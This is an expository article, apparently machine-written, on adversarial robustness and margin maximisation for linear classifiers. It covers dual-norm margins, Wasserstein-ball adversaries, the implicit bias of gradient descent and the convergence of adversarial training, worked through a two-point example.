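# Adversarial robustness and margin maximisation in linear and general classifiers, and the role of the perturbation cost

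## Margins, norms and the cost of moving a data point

A classifier is a function that gives each input a label, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or the name of an object for a photograph. Adversarial robustness is its ability to label inputs correctly even when someone makes small changes to them to cause mistakes. A classifier's margin at a data point is the distance from that point to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong.

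The support vector machine maximises the margin by placing the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training points. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, trace the method to papers from 1963 and 1992. Adversarial perturbations became an active subject about twenty years after the second paper, when researchers found that changes too small to see could make the best image classifiers of the time misclassify images. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, cite those findings, from 2013 and 2014, as background to their analysis.

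Adversarial robustness and margin maximisation seem to share a goal, because a large margin means that an adversary has to move a data point a long way to change its label. Making this precise requires a measure of distance and a budget for the adversary. Whether robust training maximises a margin, and which margin, depends on four choices: the family of classifiers, the cost of a perturbation, the rule that divides the budget among the data points, and the loss function. For linear classifiers, we can work out the effect of each choice by hand.

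### Scores, perturbations and norms

A linear classifier for two classes has a weight vector $w$, with one number for each coordinate of the input, and an intercept $b$. Its score at an input $x$ is $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$, and the sign of the score is the predicted label, $+1$ or $-1$. The points where the score is zero make up the decision boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in general. Multiplying the score by the true label $y$ gives the score margin $y f(x)$, positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. A score of exactly zero counts as an error, in the convention of Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*. (With more than two classes there is one output per class, and the true class's output minus the largest other output takes the place of $y f(x)$.)

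An adversary adds a perturbation $\delta$ to $x$. The size of the perturbation depends on the norm, the rule for measuring its length. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change in any coordinate, and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Adding 0.01 to each of 10,000 pixels gives a perturbation with l-infinity length 0.01, l2 length 1 and l1 length 100.

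Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, give the usual argument for the l-infinity norm, which is that digital quantisation stops measuring devices from registering a change below a certain size in each pixel. They call the norm "a reasonable but arbitrary choice", because a human observer also notices how many pixels have changed. They treat the choice of norm as a technicality of little practical importance, except that it fixes the direction in which an attacker should move. That exception matters a good deal for margins, because the norm can determine which of two classifiers is more robust, even on a dataset of two points.

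Franceschi and colleagues define the worst-case perturbation at $x$ as the shortest one that changes the predicted label, and compare it with noise drawn uniformly from a ball. For a linear classifier in $d$ dimensions, l2 noise has to be longer than the worst-case perturbation by a factor of order $\sqrt d$ to change the label with a given small probability. A colour image 224 pixels square has about 150,000 coordinates, so the factor is in the hundreds, and a classifier that is robust to noise may still fail under a tiny change in the worst-case direction. In other norms the factor depends on the weight vector $w$. If only the first weight is non-zero, only one coordinate affects the label, so l-infinity noise is about as dangerous as a worst-case perturbation.

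The most that a perturbation of length one can add to the score is the dual norm of $w$:

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|u\|\le 1} w\cdot u .$$

When the l2 norm measures perturbations, the best direction $u$ is $w$ scaled to length one, and the dual norm is again the l2 norm. Under l-infinity, the adversary can change every coordinate by up to one, so the best $u$ is the vector of signs of the weights, and the dual norm is the l1 norm of $w$, the sum of the absolute weights. Under l1, the best $u$ changes only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, so the dual norm is the l-infinity norm.

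### From the dual norm to the margin

To bring a point to the boundary, the adversary has to cancel its score. That means $w\cdot(x+\delta)+b=0$, or $w\cdot\delta=-f(x)$. By the definition of the dual norm, a perturbation of length $\|\delta\|$ changes the score by at most $\|\delta\|\,\|w\|_*$, so $\|\delta\|$ must be at least $|f(x)|/\|w\|_*$. A perturbation of exactly that length does the job: take a $u$ of length one with $w\cdot u=\|w\|_*$ and set $\delta=-\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_*}u$. The distance from $x$ to the boundary is therefore

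$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_*}.$$

The formula is older than the literature on adversarial examples. Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, used the closed form for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm to find a plane that minimises the summed distances of the misclassified points. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) credits another 1997 paper, by Melachrinoudis, with the explicit nearest point for all lp norms. Franceschi and colleagues prove the l-infinity case by picturing a cube that grows around $x$ until it first touches the hyperplane. The points of contact include a corner of the cube, and the signs of the weights determine which corner.

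For a correctly classified point, this distance is the input margin, $y f(x)/\|w\|_*$. A misclassified point has input margin zero, since the nearest error is the point itself. The input margin of a dataset is the smallest input margin among its points. Curved boundaries have no such general formula. If the boundary is nearly flat around the boundary point closest to $x$, as Franceschi and colleagues assume for deep networks, the gradient of the score at that point replaces $w$ in the formula.

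Now fix a perturbation radius $r$, the largest change that the adversary may make to each input, and look for the lowest score margin within reach. After the perturbation the score margin is $y(w\cdot x+b)+y\,w\cdot\delta$. The adversary controls only the last term, and its lowest value is $-r\|w\|_*$. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) uses the same step in a proof about distances to a hyperplane. The worst score margin is

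$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le r} y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big)=y(w\cdot x+b)-r\|w\|_* .$$

The worst perturbation depends on the weights and the label but not on $x$, so the adversary pushes all the positive points in one direction and all the negative points in the opposite direction.

A linear classifier classifies every training point correctly under every allowed perturbation if and only if each point's worst score margin is positive. This is equivalent to $r < y_i f(x_i)/\|w\|_*$ for every $i$, which means that $r$ is smaller than the input margin of the dataset. The critical radius of a linear classifier is therefore its input margin, and the linear classifier with the largest critical radius is the one that maximises the input margin in the norm that measures the perturbations. At the critical radius, a perturbation can move some point onto the boundary, which counts as an error.

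*Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) describes the same threshold in terms of the data, for boundaries through the origin. When the radius is below the maximum margin, every dataset the adversary can produce is still separable, meaning that some linear classifier classifies every point correctly. Above the maximum margin, the adversary can produce a dataset that no linear classifier separates.

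### Two points and two best classifiers

Suppose a dataset has two points, $(1/2, 1/2)$ with label $+1$ and $(-1/2, -1/4)$ with label $-1$, and the boundary must pass through the origin, so $b=0$. With weights $(2,1)$, the first point has score $2\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1.5$ and the second has score $-1.25$. Multiplying each score by its label gives score margins of $1.5$ and $1.25$. The dataset's input margin is the smaller score margin, $1.25$, divided by the dual norm of the weights.

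| Weights | Score margins | l2 norm of $w$ | l2 input margin | l1 norm of $w$ | l-infinity input margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,1)$ | 1.5 and 1.25 | 2.236 | 0.559 | 3 | 0.417 |
| $(1,0)$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Of the two directions, $(2,1)$ has the larger margin under l2 and $(1,0)$ has the larger margin under l-infinity. No other direction does better in either norm. Every boundary in the comparison passes through the origin, so no margin can exceed the distance from a data point to the origin. For $(-1/2,-1/4)$ that distance is 0.559 in l2, which $(2,1)$ attains, and 0.5 in l-infinity, which $(1,0)$ attains. The same point illustrates the threshold that Li and colleagues describe. Once the perturbation radius reaches this distance, the adversary can move the point to the origin, where every classifier of this kind has score zero.

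An adversary with l-infinity radius 0.45 can fool the classifier $(2,1)$ but not $(1,0)$. Against $(2,1)$, it adds 0.45 to both coordinates of the second point and moves it to $(-0.05, 0.20)$, where the score is $+0.10$ and the label is wrong. The worst-case formula agrees, giving a score margin of $1.25-0.45\cdot3=-0.10$. Against $(1,0)$, the worst score margin is still positive, at $0.5-0.45=0.05$. The outcome reverses with an l2 radius of 0.53, where the worst score margin is about 0.065 for $(2,1)$ and $-0.03$ for $(1,0)$.

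The l2 and l-infinity margins still favour different classifiers when the boundary need not pass through the origin. The largest l2 margin then rises to 0.625, with weights $(4,3)$ and $b=-3/8$, but the l-infinity margin of that classifier is only 0.446, while $(1,0)$ still has 0.5. When a classifier uses both coordinates, an l-infinity adversary can change each by the full amount at once, whereas an l2 adversary has to divide a fixed length between them.

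### Three ways to limit an adversary

So far, the adversary could move every point by up to its own fixed radius at once. Xu and colleagues call such sets of perturbations "box-type" and consider them too pessimistic, because they allow the worst disturbance to affect many samples simultaneously. They instead limit the total perturbation across all points, for example $\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c$, so the adversary may use all of $c$ on one point or divide it among many. Which limit is realistic depends on the threat. A spammer who can rewrite each message a little has roughly a separate limit per message, whereas a limit on the total suits disturbances that are unlikely to be at their worst on every point.

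The third kind of limit concerns the data distribution. A dataset of $n$ points can be treated as a distribution with probability $1/n$ at each point. A transport cost $c(x,x')$, commonly the distance $\|x-x'\|$, is the cost of moving one unit of probability from $x$ to $x'$. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions, which computer scientists also call the earth mover's distance, is the smallest total cost of rearranging one into the other. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2019) defines the Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ around the data as the set of all distributions within Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the data distribution. Since the probabilities sum to one, the total cost is also an average, so $\rho$ limits the average cost of the movement.

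The perturbation cost must also be defined for changes to the label $y$. Most work on adversarial robustness makes this cost infinite, so that an adversary can alter the input but not its label. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues find this assumption odd as a model of data, because it leaves no uncertainty in the outputs, and they also allow a finite cost in their treatment of regression.

The two-point dataset shows how a Wasserstein ball works. Each point carries probability 1/2, the cost is the distance moved, and the budget is 0.1. The adversary can shift both points by 0.1, since $\tfrac12\cdot0.1+\tfrac12\cdot0.1=0.1$, or shift one point by 0.2 and leave the other in place, at the same cost. For the same cost again, it can move probability 0.2 from one point a distance of 0.5 and leave the rest of that point's probability behind, which neither of the other two limits permits. The boundary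 of the classifier $(1,0)$ is 0.5 away from both points, so the first two attacks don't reach it, while the third puts probability 0.2 on it.

The table compares the three limits on an adversary attacking the classifier $(1,0)$, with the average perturbation held equal. With two points, a radius of 0.1 for each point corresponds to a shared total of 0.2 and an average transport cost of 0.1. Each entry is the highest error rate the adversary can cause.

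| Average spending | Radius for each point | Total shared by all points | Average cost of moving probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the adversary can move each point by up to a fixed radius, neither point is misclassified until the radius reaches the input margin, and then both are. If the limit is on the total distance moved, the points are misclassified one at a time as the limit grows. If the limit is on the average cost over the distribution, any positive budget causes some error, because the adversary can use it all to move a small amount of probability across the decision boundary.

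The first limit is nevertheless a special case of the third. Let movement be free up to distance $r$ and infinitely expensive beyond it:

$$c_r(x,x')=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \|x-x'\|\le r,\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A rearrangement has zero cost if it moves no probability further than $r$, and infinite cost otherwise. For any finite budget $\rho$, the ball therefore contains exactly the distributions that the adversary can make by moving probability mass a distance of at most $r$. The adversary can split the mass at a point among several destinations, but gains nothing by it, because the expected loss averages over the pieces and moving all the mass to the worst point within $r$ does at least as much harm.

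*An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (2024) expresses the same limit through the infinity-Wasserstein distance, which measures the longest distance that any of the probability has to travel, not the average. *Adversarial flows* (2024) reformulates adversarial training in a similar way, with an infinite cost for changing labels. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, cite proofs that the fixed-radius problem and the problem with cost $c_r$ have the same optimal value and share an optimal classifier when the classifier can take any form and the loss counts errors.

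Kim and Kwon also show that the smoother cost $(\|x-x'\|/r)^p$ approaches $c_r$ as the power $p$ grows. At $p=10$ a move of 0.9 radii costs 0.35 and a move of 1.1 radii costs 2.6. At $p=100$ the costs are about 0.00003 and 14,000. In the limit the cost is zero inside the radius, one exactly at the radius and infinite outside. They prefer the smooth versions because the abrupt cost makes the worst-case error jump. In their example three equally likely classes sit at $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the adversary has l1 radius 1. All three points can reach the origin, where no classifier can do better than guess, so the lowest possible error is 2/3. If the third point moves outwards even slightly, the lowest possible error falls to 1/3.

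A transport cost also extends the margin beyond linear classifiers and norms. Ho-Nguyen and Wright define the margin of a data point, or its "distance to misclassification", as the lowest cost of moving it to a point that the classifier gets wrong. With a linear classifier and a norm as the cost, their definition gives the dual-norm formula again. They require every nonzero movement to have a positive cost, which excludes $c_r$. Under $c_r$, the lowest cost of reaching an error is zero for points with input margin at most $r$ and infinite for the rest. The share of points in the first group is the robust error at radius $r$, but $c_r$ does not distinguish a point whose input margin is just above $r$ from one whose margin is much larger.

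### Loss functions and the two meanings of margin

Training algorithms minimise a loss and seldom use distances directly. The usual losses for two classes depend only on the score margin $z=y f(x)$.

- The 0-1 loss is 1 if $z\le0$ and 0 otherwise, so its average over a dataset is the share of errors.
- The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is $\max\{0,1-z\}$. It is zero once the score margin reaches 1.
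- The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$. It falls as $z$ grows but never reaches zero.

At a score margin of 0.5, the 0-1 loss is 0, the hinge loss is 0.5 and the logistic loss is 0.47. At a score margin of $-1$, they are 1, 2 and 1.31. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues describe the hinge and logistic losses as convex approximations of the 0-1 loss, which is discontinuous and much harder to minimise.

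None of the three losses increases as $z$ grows. An adversary therefore maximises the loss at a point by minimising the score margin, so we can find the worst-case loss by substituting the worst-case margin. The largest value of a loss $L$ within radius $r$ is $L\big(y f(x)-r\|w\|_*\big)$. For the hinge loss, this is $\max\{0,\,1-y f(x)+r\|w\|_*\}$.

A high score margin says nothing about distance by itself. Multiply the weights $(2,1)$ by ten in the two-point example. The boundary stays where it was and so does the l2 input margin of 0.559, but the smallest score margin goes from 1.25 to 12.5, and the logistic loss at that point goes from 0.25 to about 0.000004. The classifier has become no more robust. Only after division by the dual norm of $w$ does a linear score margin become an input margin. (For neural networks, dividing by the size of all the weights gives a different quantity, the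 parameter margin, which in general is not a distance between inputs.)

With an adversary, larger weights can raise the loss. Scaling up the weights multiplies the worst score margin $y f(x)-r\|w\|_*$ by the same factor, so its sign stays the same and a negative margin becomes more negative. At l-infinity radius 0.45, the weights $(2,1)$ have a worst score margin of $-0.10$ on the second point and a worst hinge loss of 1.10. Multiplying these weights by ten changes the margin to $-1.0$ and the loss to 2.0. The weights $(1,0)$ have a positive worst score margin at the same radius, so multiplying them by ten raises the margin from 0.05 to 0.5 and lowers the worst hinge loss from 0.95 to 0.5.

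## Linear classifiers trained by gradient descent with a fixed radius for every point

The dual-norm formula identifies the linear classifier with the largest margin, but a training algorithm may not find it. Infinitely many linear classifiers get every point of a separable dataset right, and the margin depends on which of them the algorithm tends to reach, a tendency called its implicit bias. Here the classifier is linear and its boundary passes through the origin. A norm measures the perturbations, and every point has the same radius $r$. The loss is either the exponential loss $e^{-z}$ or the logistic loss, which is almost equal to it at large score margins $z$. The algorithm is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, by subtracting the gradient times a step size $\eta$.

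### Training without an adversary

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that plain gradient descent on the logistic loss turns towards the direction with the largest l2 margin. The result holds for every separable dataset and every starting point, provided that the step size is small enough. After $t$ steps the weights are

$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),$$

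where $\hat w$ is the shortest weight vector (in l2) whose score margin is at least 1 on every point. That vector is the solution of the support vector machine for separable data. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset and otherwise grows no faster than $\log\log t$, so the first term eventually dominates.

The exponential tail of the loss explains the result. Each point moves the weights in the direction $yx$ by an amount roughly proportional to $e^{-z}$. As the weights grow, the points with the smallest score margins cause nearly all of the movement, and the weight vector becomes a non-negative combination of those points. A separating vector with this property satisfies the optimality conditions of the support vector machine.

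The two-point dataset shows how this happens. Only the product $yx$ affects training, so we can reflect the negative point $(-1/2,-1/4)$ through the origin and treat the dataset as $(1/2,1/2)$ and $(1/2,1/4)$, both with label $+1$. Here $\hat w=(1.6,\,0.8)$, which has score margin 1 on $(1/2,1/4)$ and 1.2 on $(1/2,1/2)$. At step $t$ the nearer point moves the weights by an amount of order $1/t$ and the other by an amount of order $t^{-1.2}$. The first series grows like $\log t$ and the second converges, so only the nearer point determines the direction of the weights in the limit. The ratio of the two rates, $t^{-0.2}$, shrinks slowly and is still about 6% after a million steps.

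Soudry and colleagues show that the error in the direction and the shortfall in the margin typically fall as $1/\log t$, while the loss falls as $1/t$. Halving an error of order $1/\log t$ means squaring the number of steps, for example from a million to a trillion. They offer this slow convergence as a reason why it can help to keep training after the training error is zero and the loss is tiny.

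The l2 norm in this result comes from gradient descent, not from the loss, and other update rules, such as steepest descent in another norm, lead to other margins. The result also applies only to boundaries through the origin. The usual way to add an intercept is to give every input an extra coordinate equal to 1, but gradient descent then favours a small $\|w\|_2^2+b^2$ instead of a small $\|w\|_2^2$. The difference is negligible for the two points, which get an l2 margin of 0.62498 when 0.625 is possible.

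### What the adversary changes

Li and colleagues study adversarial training with the exponential loss. At each step, the algorithm finds the worst perturbation of every point for the current weights and then takes one gradient step on the perturbed points. Since the worst score margin is $y\,w\cdot x-r\|w\|_*$, the whole procedure amounts to gradient descent on the robust loss

$$L_r(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\exp\big(-y_i\,w\cdot x_i+r\|w\|_*\big).$$

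Let $\gamma$ be the largest input margin that any linear classifier attains on the data, measured in the perturbation norm. If $r<\gamma$, scaling the weights of a classifier with margin $\gamma$ to dual norm $a$ makes every term of the sum at most $e^{-a(\gamma-r)}$, so the loss approaches zero as $a$ grows. Since the loss is positive at any finite weights, no finite weights minimise it.

If $r$ exceeds the largest achievable margin $\gamma$, every classifier has at least one point with a score margin of at most $\gamma\|w\|_*$, and the loss at that point is at least $e^{(r-\gamma)\|w\|_*}$. The loss therefore grows without bound as $\|w\|_*$ increases, so its minimum lies at finite weights. Dividing the optimality condition by the common factor $e^{r\|w\|_*}$ gives the condition for minimising the ordinary loss plus a penalty $\lambda\|w\|_*$, where $\lambda$ is $r$ times the ordinary loss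 at that minimum. Adversarial training with $r>\gamma$ is therefore the same as norm-regularised training on clean data.

The penalty can make the best weights all zero. The average of the two points is $(0.5,\,0.375)$, whose l-infinity length is 0.5, so no weights have an average score margin above $0.5\|w\|_1$. An l-infinity adversary with a radius above 0.5 reduces the margin of any non-zero weights by more than that, so the best weights are zero. With l2 perturbations, the best weights are finite and non-zero for radii between 0.559, the largest l2 margin, and 0.625, the l2 length of the average, and they are zero for larger radii.

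Below $\gamma$, the implicit bias determines the result. Li and colleagues prove that the weights turn towards the direction that attains

$$m(r)=\max_{\|w\|_2=1}\ \min_i\ \big(y_i\,w\cdot x_i-r\|w\|_*\big).$$

This is the l2 margin of an enlarged dataset, in which the ball of radius $r$ around each training point has that point's label. It is called a mixed-norm margin because the l2 norm in the constraint comes from gradient descent and the dual norm in the subtracted term comes from the adversary. Maximising it is equivalent to minimising $\|w\|_2+\kappa\|w\|_*$ subject to a score margin of at least 1 on every training point, for some $\kappa$ that depends on $r$.

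With l2 perturbations both norms are l2, so the adversary subtracts the same $r$ from the margin of every classifier of length one. The ranking of classifiers does not change, and gradient descent still learns the l2 maximum-margin direction, as it would without an adversary. With l-infinity perturbations the adversary subtracts $r\|w\|_1$. For classifiers of length one, this is about $1.34r$ in the direction $(2,1)$ and $r$ in the direction $(1,0)$, so the ranking can change.

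### Why each step makes progress

The key step of the proof is short. Let $v$ be the unit vector that attains $m(r)$. The negative gradient of the robust loss is an average of the perturbed points $y_i(x_i+\delta_i)$, each multiplied by its own loss. The adversary chose the $\delta_i$ to do as much damage as possible to the current weights $w$, but they are still allowed perturbations, and $v$ has a score margin of at least $m(r)$ on every allowed perturbation of every point. Taking the product with $v$ therefore gives

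$$-\nabla L_r(w)\cdot v\ \ge\ m(r)\,L_r(w)>0 .$$

Each step has a positive component along $v$, whatever the current weights are. The weights therefore stay away from the origin. This is necessary because the norm in the robust loss is not differentiable at the origin, so the usual analysis of gradient descent does not apply there.

The inequality also gives the limit. It implies that the length of the gradient is at least $m(r)$ times the loss, so with a small step size each step multiplies the loss by at most about $e^{-\eta\,m(r)\|\nabla L_r\|}$. Let $S$ be the sum of $\eta\|\nabla L_r\|$ over all steps so far. The loss is at most a constant times $e^{-m(r)S}$, and no single point's loss exceeds $n$ times the average, so the smallest worst-case score margin is at least $m(r)S$ minus a constant. The weights have moved a total distance $S$ from the origin, so their length is at most $S$.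 Dividing the margin by the length gives

$$\min_i\frac{y_i\,w\cdot x_i-r\|w\|_*}{\|w\|_2}\ \ge\ m(r)-\frac{\text{constant}}{\|w\|_2}.$$

No weights can have a normalised margin above $m(r)$, and the shortfall from $m(r)$ is inversely proportional to the length of $w$. Because the loss goes to zero, the length of $w$ goes to infinity, so the normalised margin converges to $m(r)$. Only one direction attains $m(r)$, so the direction of $w$ converges to it. Anything that makes $w$ grow faster also speeds up convergence.

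### Small and large radii on the two points

Suppose an l-infinity adversary with radius $r$ attacks the two points. While both weights are positive, the worst perturbation subtracts $r$ from both coordinates, which moves the points to $(0.5-r,\,0.5-r)$ and $(0.5-r,\,0.25-r)$. For $r<0.25$ the second of these is the closest point to the origin in the enlarged dataset, and the learned direction is proportional to it:

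$$w\ \propto\ (0.5-r,\ 0.25-r).$$

The second weight reaches zero at $r=0.25$. For larger radii up to 0.5, the square around $(1/2,1/4)$ crosses the horizontal axis and its closest point to the origin is $(0.5-r,\,0)$, so the learned direction stays at $(1,0)$.

| Radius in training | Learned weights, scaled | l-infinity input margin | l2 input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.5) | 0.417 | 0.559 |
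| 0.1 | (1, 0.375) | 0.432 | 0.556 |
| 0.2 | (1, 0.167) | 0.464 | 0.534 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Training against an l-infinity adversary with radius 0.1 raises the l-infinity margin only from 0.417 to 0.432, although 0.5 is possible. Many classifiers, including the ordinary one, already withstand a radius of 0.1. All of them can bring the robust loss arbitrarily close to zero, so minimising the loss does not favour $(1,0)$, and the l2 bias of gradient descent determines which one it finds. The adversary still changes the result somewhat, because the enlarged dataset differs from the original.

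Driving the robust loss to zero requires an l-infinity margin above $r$, and no classifier has one above $\gamma$. The margin must therefore approach $\gamma$ as $r$ does, and Li and colleagues conclude that the classifier converges to the one with the largest margin in the adversary's norm. In the two-point example, the learned classifier is already optimal at $r = \gamma/2$, but in general it may be optimal only in the limit as $r$ approaches $\gamma$.

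Li and colleagues give a similar example to show that adversarial training does not simply maximise the margin in the adversary's norm instead of the l2 margin. Their points are $(10,1)$ with label $+1$ and $(-10,-1)$ with label $-1$, and the l-infinity radius is 0.5. The learned direction is $(19,1)$, which lies between $(10,1)$, the best direction under l2, and $(1,0)$, the best under l-infinity. The l-infinity margin is 9.55 for the learned direction, 9.18 for $(10,1)$ and 10 for $(1,0)$.

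### How many steps it takes

For l2 perturbations, ordinary and adversarial training have the same limiting direction, but Li and colleagues show that adversarial training can approach it much faster. A unit vector has a worst-case score margin of at most $\gamma-r$. Reducing the robust loss to about $1/t$ requires a worst-case score margin of about $\log t$, and hence a weight vector of length about $\log t/(\gamma-r)$. A radius just below $\gamma$ therefore makes the weight vector long, and because the part of it perpendicular to the best direction stays bounded, the error in direction is small.

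Training with a fixed radius lengthens the weights only by a constant factor. With $r$ at 95% of $\gamma$, they are about twenty times as long as without an adversary, but their length still grows logarithmically with the number of steps. Convergence is faster if the radius is chosen according to the planned number of steps $T$, so that $\gamma-r$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt T$. The length then grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, and one minus the cosine of the angle between the weights and the best direction falls as $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. The loss on clean data falls roughly as $e^{-\sqrt T}$ instead of $1/T$.

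This recipe requires knowing the largest margin $\gamma$ before training, which is usually not possible. The theorem also assumes that the points closest to the boundary span the whole input space, which fails for the two-point dataset because only one point is closest under l2. Li and colleagues tested the speed-up on four points in the plane, with a maximum l2 margin of 1 and a radius of 0.95. Over 25,000 steps, adversarial training lowered the clean loss and changed the direction of the weights far faster than ordinary training did. They also note that ordinary gradient descent with normalised steps reaches a similar speed, so adversarial training is not the only way to converge quickly.

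*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) studies how many steps guarantee an l2 margin of at least $r$, for a radius $r$ below $\gamma$. Ordinary gradient descent may need a number of steps exponential in $1/(\gamma-r)$, while gradient descent on adversarial examples needs only a polynomial number. The exponential number matches the slow rate that Soudry and colleagues found. After $t$ steps, the margin's shortfall from $\gamma$ is of order $1/\log t$, so it falls to $\gamma-r$ only when $\log t$ is of order $1/(\gamma-r)$.

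The polynomial step count follows from the rate at which the robust loss falls, $(\ln t)^2/t$. The logistic loss is $\ln 2$ at a score margin of zero, so once the average robust loss is below $(\ln 2)/n$, every point has a positive worst-case score margin and is more than $r$ away from the boundary. By the bound of Li and colleagues, this takes on the order of $n/(\gamma-r)^2$ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. If $\gamma-r$ is 0.05, this is 400 steps per training point, whereas $e^{1/0.05}$ is about 485 million. Charles and colleagues prove a similar polynomial bound for stochastic gradient descent, which perturbs one random point per step, if the weights are averaged over all steps.

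### Updates that fail

Training on adversarial examples doesn't by itself guarantee a large margin. Charles and colleagues consider a procedure that looks stronger than gradient descent. It keeps the adversarial examples from all earlier rounds, and in each round it switches to some classifier that correctly classifies both these examples and the original data. In the worst case, it needs a number of rounds exponential in the dimension to reach a given margin.

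The dataset has only two points, $\gamma e$ with label $+1$ and $-\gamma e$ with label $-1$, where $e$ is a unit vector. Suppose the current weights are a unit vector $w_1$. The adversary moves the positive point to $\gamma e-r w_1$. Another unit vector $w_2$ with a small margin $\varepsilon$ on the original data gives this adversarial example a score of $\varepsilon-r\,w_2\cdot w_1$, so it classifies the example correctly whenever $w_2\cdot w_1<\varepsilon/r$. Each adversarial example therefore rules out only the small-margin classifiers whose directions are too close to that of the current weights. In high dimensions there are exponentially many unit vectors at wide angles to one another, known as a spherical code, and in the worst case a training procedure can go through them one by one with a margin of $\varepsilon$ each time.

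In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues found a different failure, in which training never converges. They treat adversarial training as a game in which an adversary and a defender take turns. The adversary chooses the worst l-infinity perturbation for the current weights, and the defender then trains a regularised support vector machine to optimality on the perturbed data. The input coordinates are independent given the label, and each has a mean proportional to the label. A coordinate is non-robust if the absolute value of its mean is no larger than the adversary's radius.

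If a coordinate has mean $0.1y$ and a positive weight, an adversary with radius 0.2 shifts it by $-0.2y$, so its mean becomes $-0.1y$. The best weight on the shifted data is negative or zero. If it is negative, the adversary instead shifts the original coordinate by $+0.2y$, its mean becomes $0.3y$, and the best weight is positive or zero. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight of every non-robust coordinate alternates in sign this way. When there are enough such coordinates and the regularisation is strong enough, their weights stay away from zero and training doesn't converge. In a synthetic experiment with 10,000 training points, this alternating procedure produced a classifier with perfect accuracy on clean data and zero accuracy under attack.

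The game has a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its choice alone. The adversary shifts each non-robust coordinate by its mean, which makes the coordinate uninformative, so the defender gives it zero weight. The classifier is the same in every equilibrium. Minimising the robust loss directly, with a formula substituted for the worst perturbation, also puts zero weight on the non-robust coordinates.

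The problem therefore comes from the update, not the robust loss. Charles and colleagues cite Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient of the loss on the worst-case perturbed points, with the perturbations held fixed, is also a gradient of the robust loss. (At a kink it is one of several possible gradients, called subgradients.) One gradient step on adversarial examples is therefore a gradient step on the robust loss. If training instead continues to optimality before the adversary recomputes the perturbations, it minimises the loss on points that are no longer the worst ones for the new weights.

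### Large steps and faster methods

The step sizes in these proofs are small, and for l-infinity perturbations they are too small to be practical. According to Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, the analysis of Li and colleagues requires step sizes below about $e^{-\sqrt d}$ in $d$ dimensions, up to a constant in the exponent. For 10,000 coordinates, this expression is about $10^{-44}$. Feng and Paudice prove that, for the logistic loss and l-infinity perturbations, gradient descent converges to the same mixed-norm direction with any constant step size. They also improve the bound on the distance to that direction from $1/\sqrt{\ln t}$ to $\ln\ln t/\ln t$.

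No better rate holds for every dataset. Feng and Paudice prove this using the two-point dataset, with the negative point reflected, at radius 0.25, the radius at which the second weight of the learned direction reaches zero. The perturbed points are $(0.25,\,0.25)$ and $(0.25,\,0)$. Both increase the first weight, which grows as $4\ln t$. Only $(0.25,\,0.25)$ increases the second weight, and its share of the gradient falls as that weight grows, so the second weight grows as $4\ln\ln t$. The ratio of the second weight to the first is $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, which is 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. The direction converges to $(1,0)$, but for any practical number of steps the classifier still uses the second coordinate.

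The convergence guarantee is weaker for the robust loss than for the direction. For a fixed dataset, Feng and Paudice's theorem implies that the robust loss falls as $1/t$, up to logarithmic factors. But the constant depends on the dataset, and they show that no bound can hold uniformly over all datasets. For any radius $r$ between 0 and 2 and any number of steps $T>64/r$, they construct a dataset on which, for every constant step size, the robust loss after $T$ steps is above a positive constant that depends only on $r$.

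The dataset is a single point with one large coordinate, equal to 2, and $16T^4$ small coordinates, each equal to $1/(4T^2)$. With radius $r=1$ and $T=100$ steps, there are 1.6 billion small coordinates, each equal to 1/40,000. The first step from zero gives each of them a weight of $\eta/80{,}000$, and together these weights add $20{,}000\,\eta$ to the l1 norm. The adversary subtracts that amount from the score margin, while the large coordinate contributes only $\eta$ after perturbation. Later steps push the small weights back towards zero but overshoot, because the gradient of the l1 norm does not shrink as a weight approaches zero. A very small step size avoids the large penalty, but then the weight on the large coordinate hardly grows in $T$ steps. If training continues indefinitely, the loss increases at infinitely many steps.

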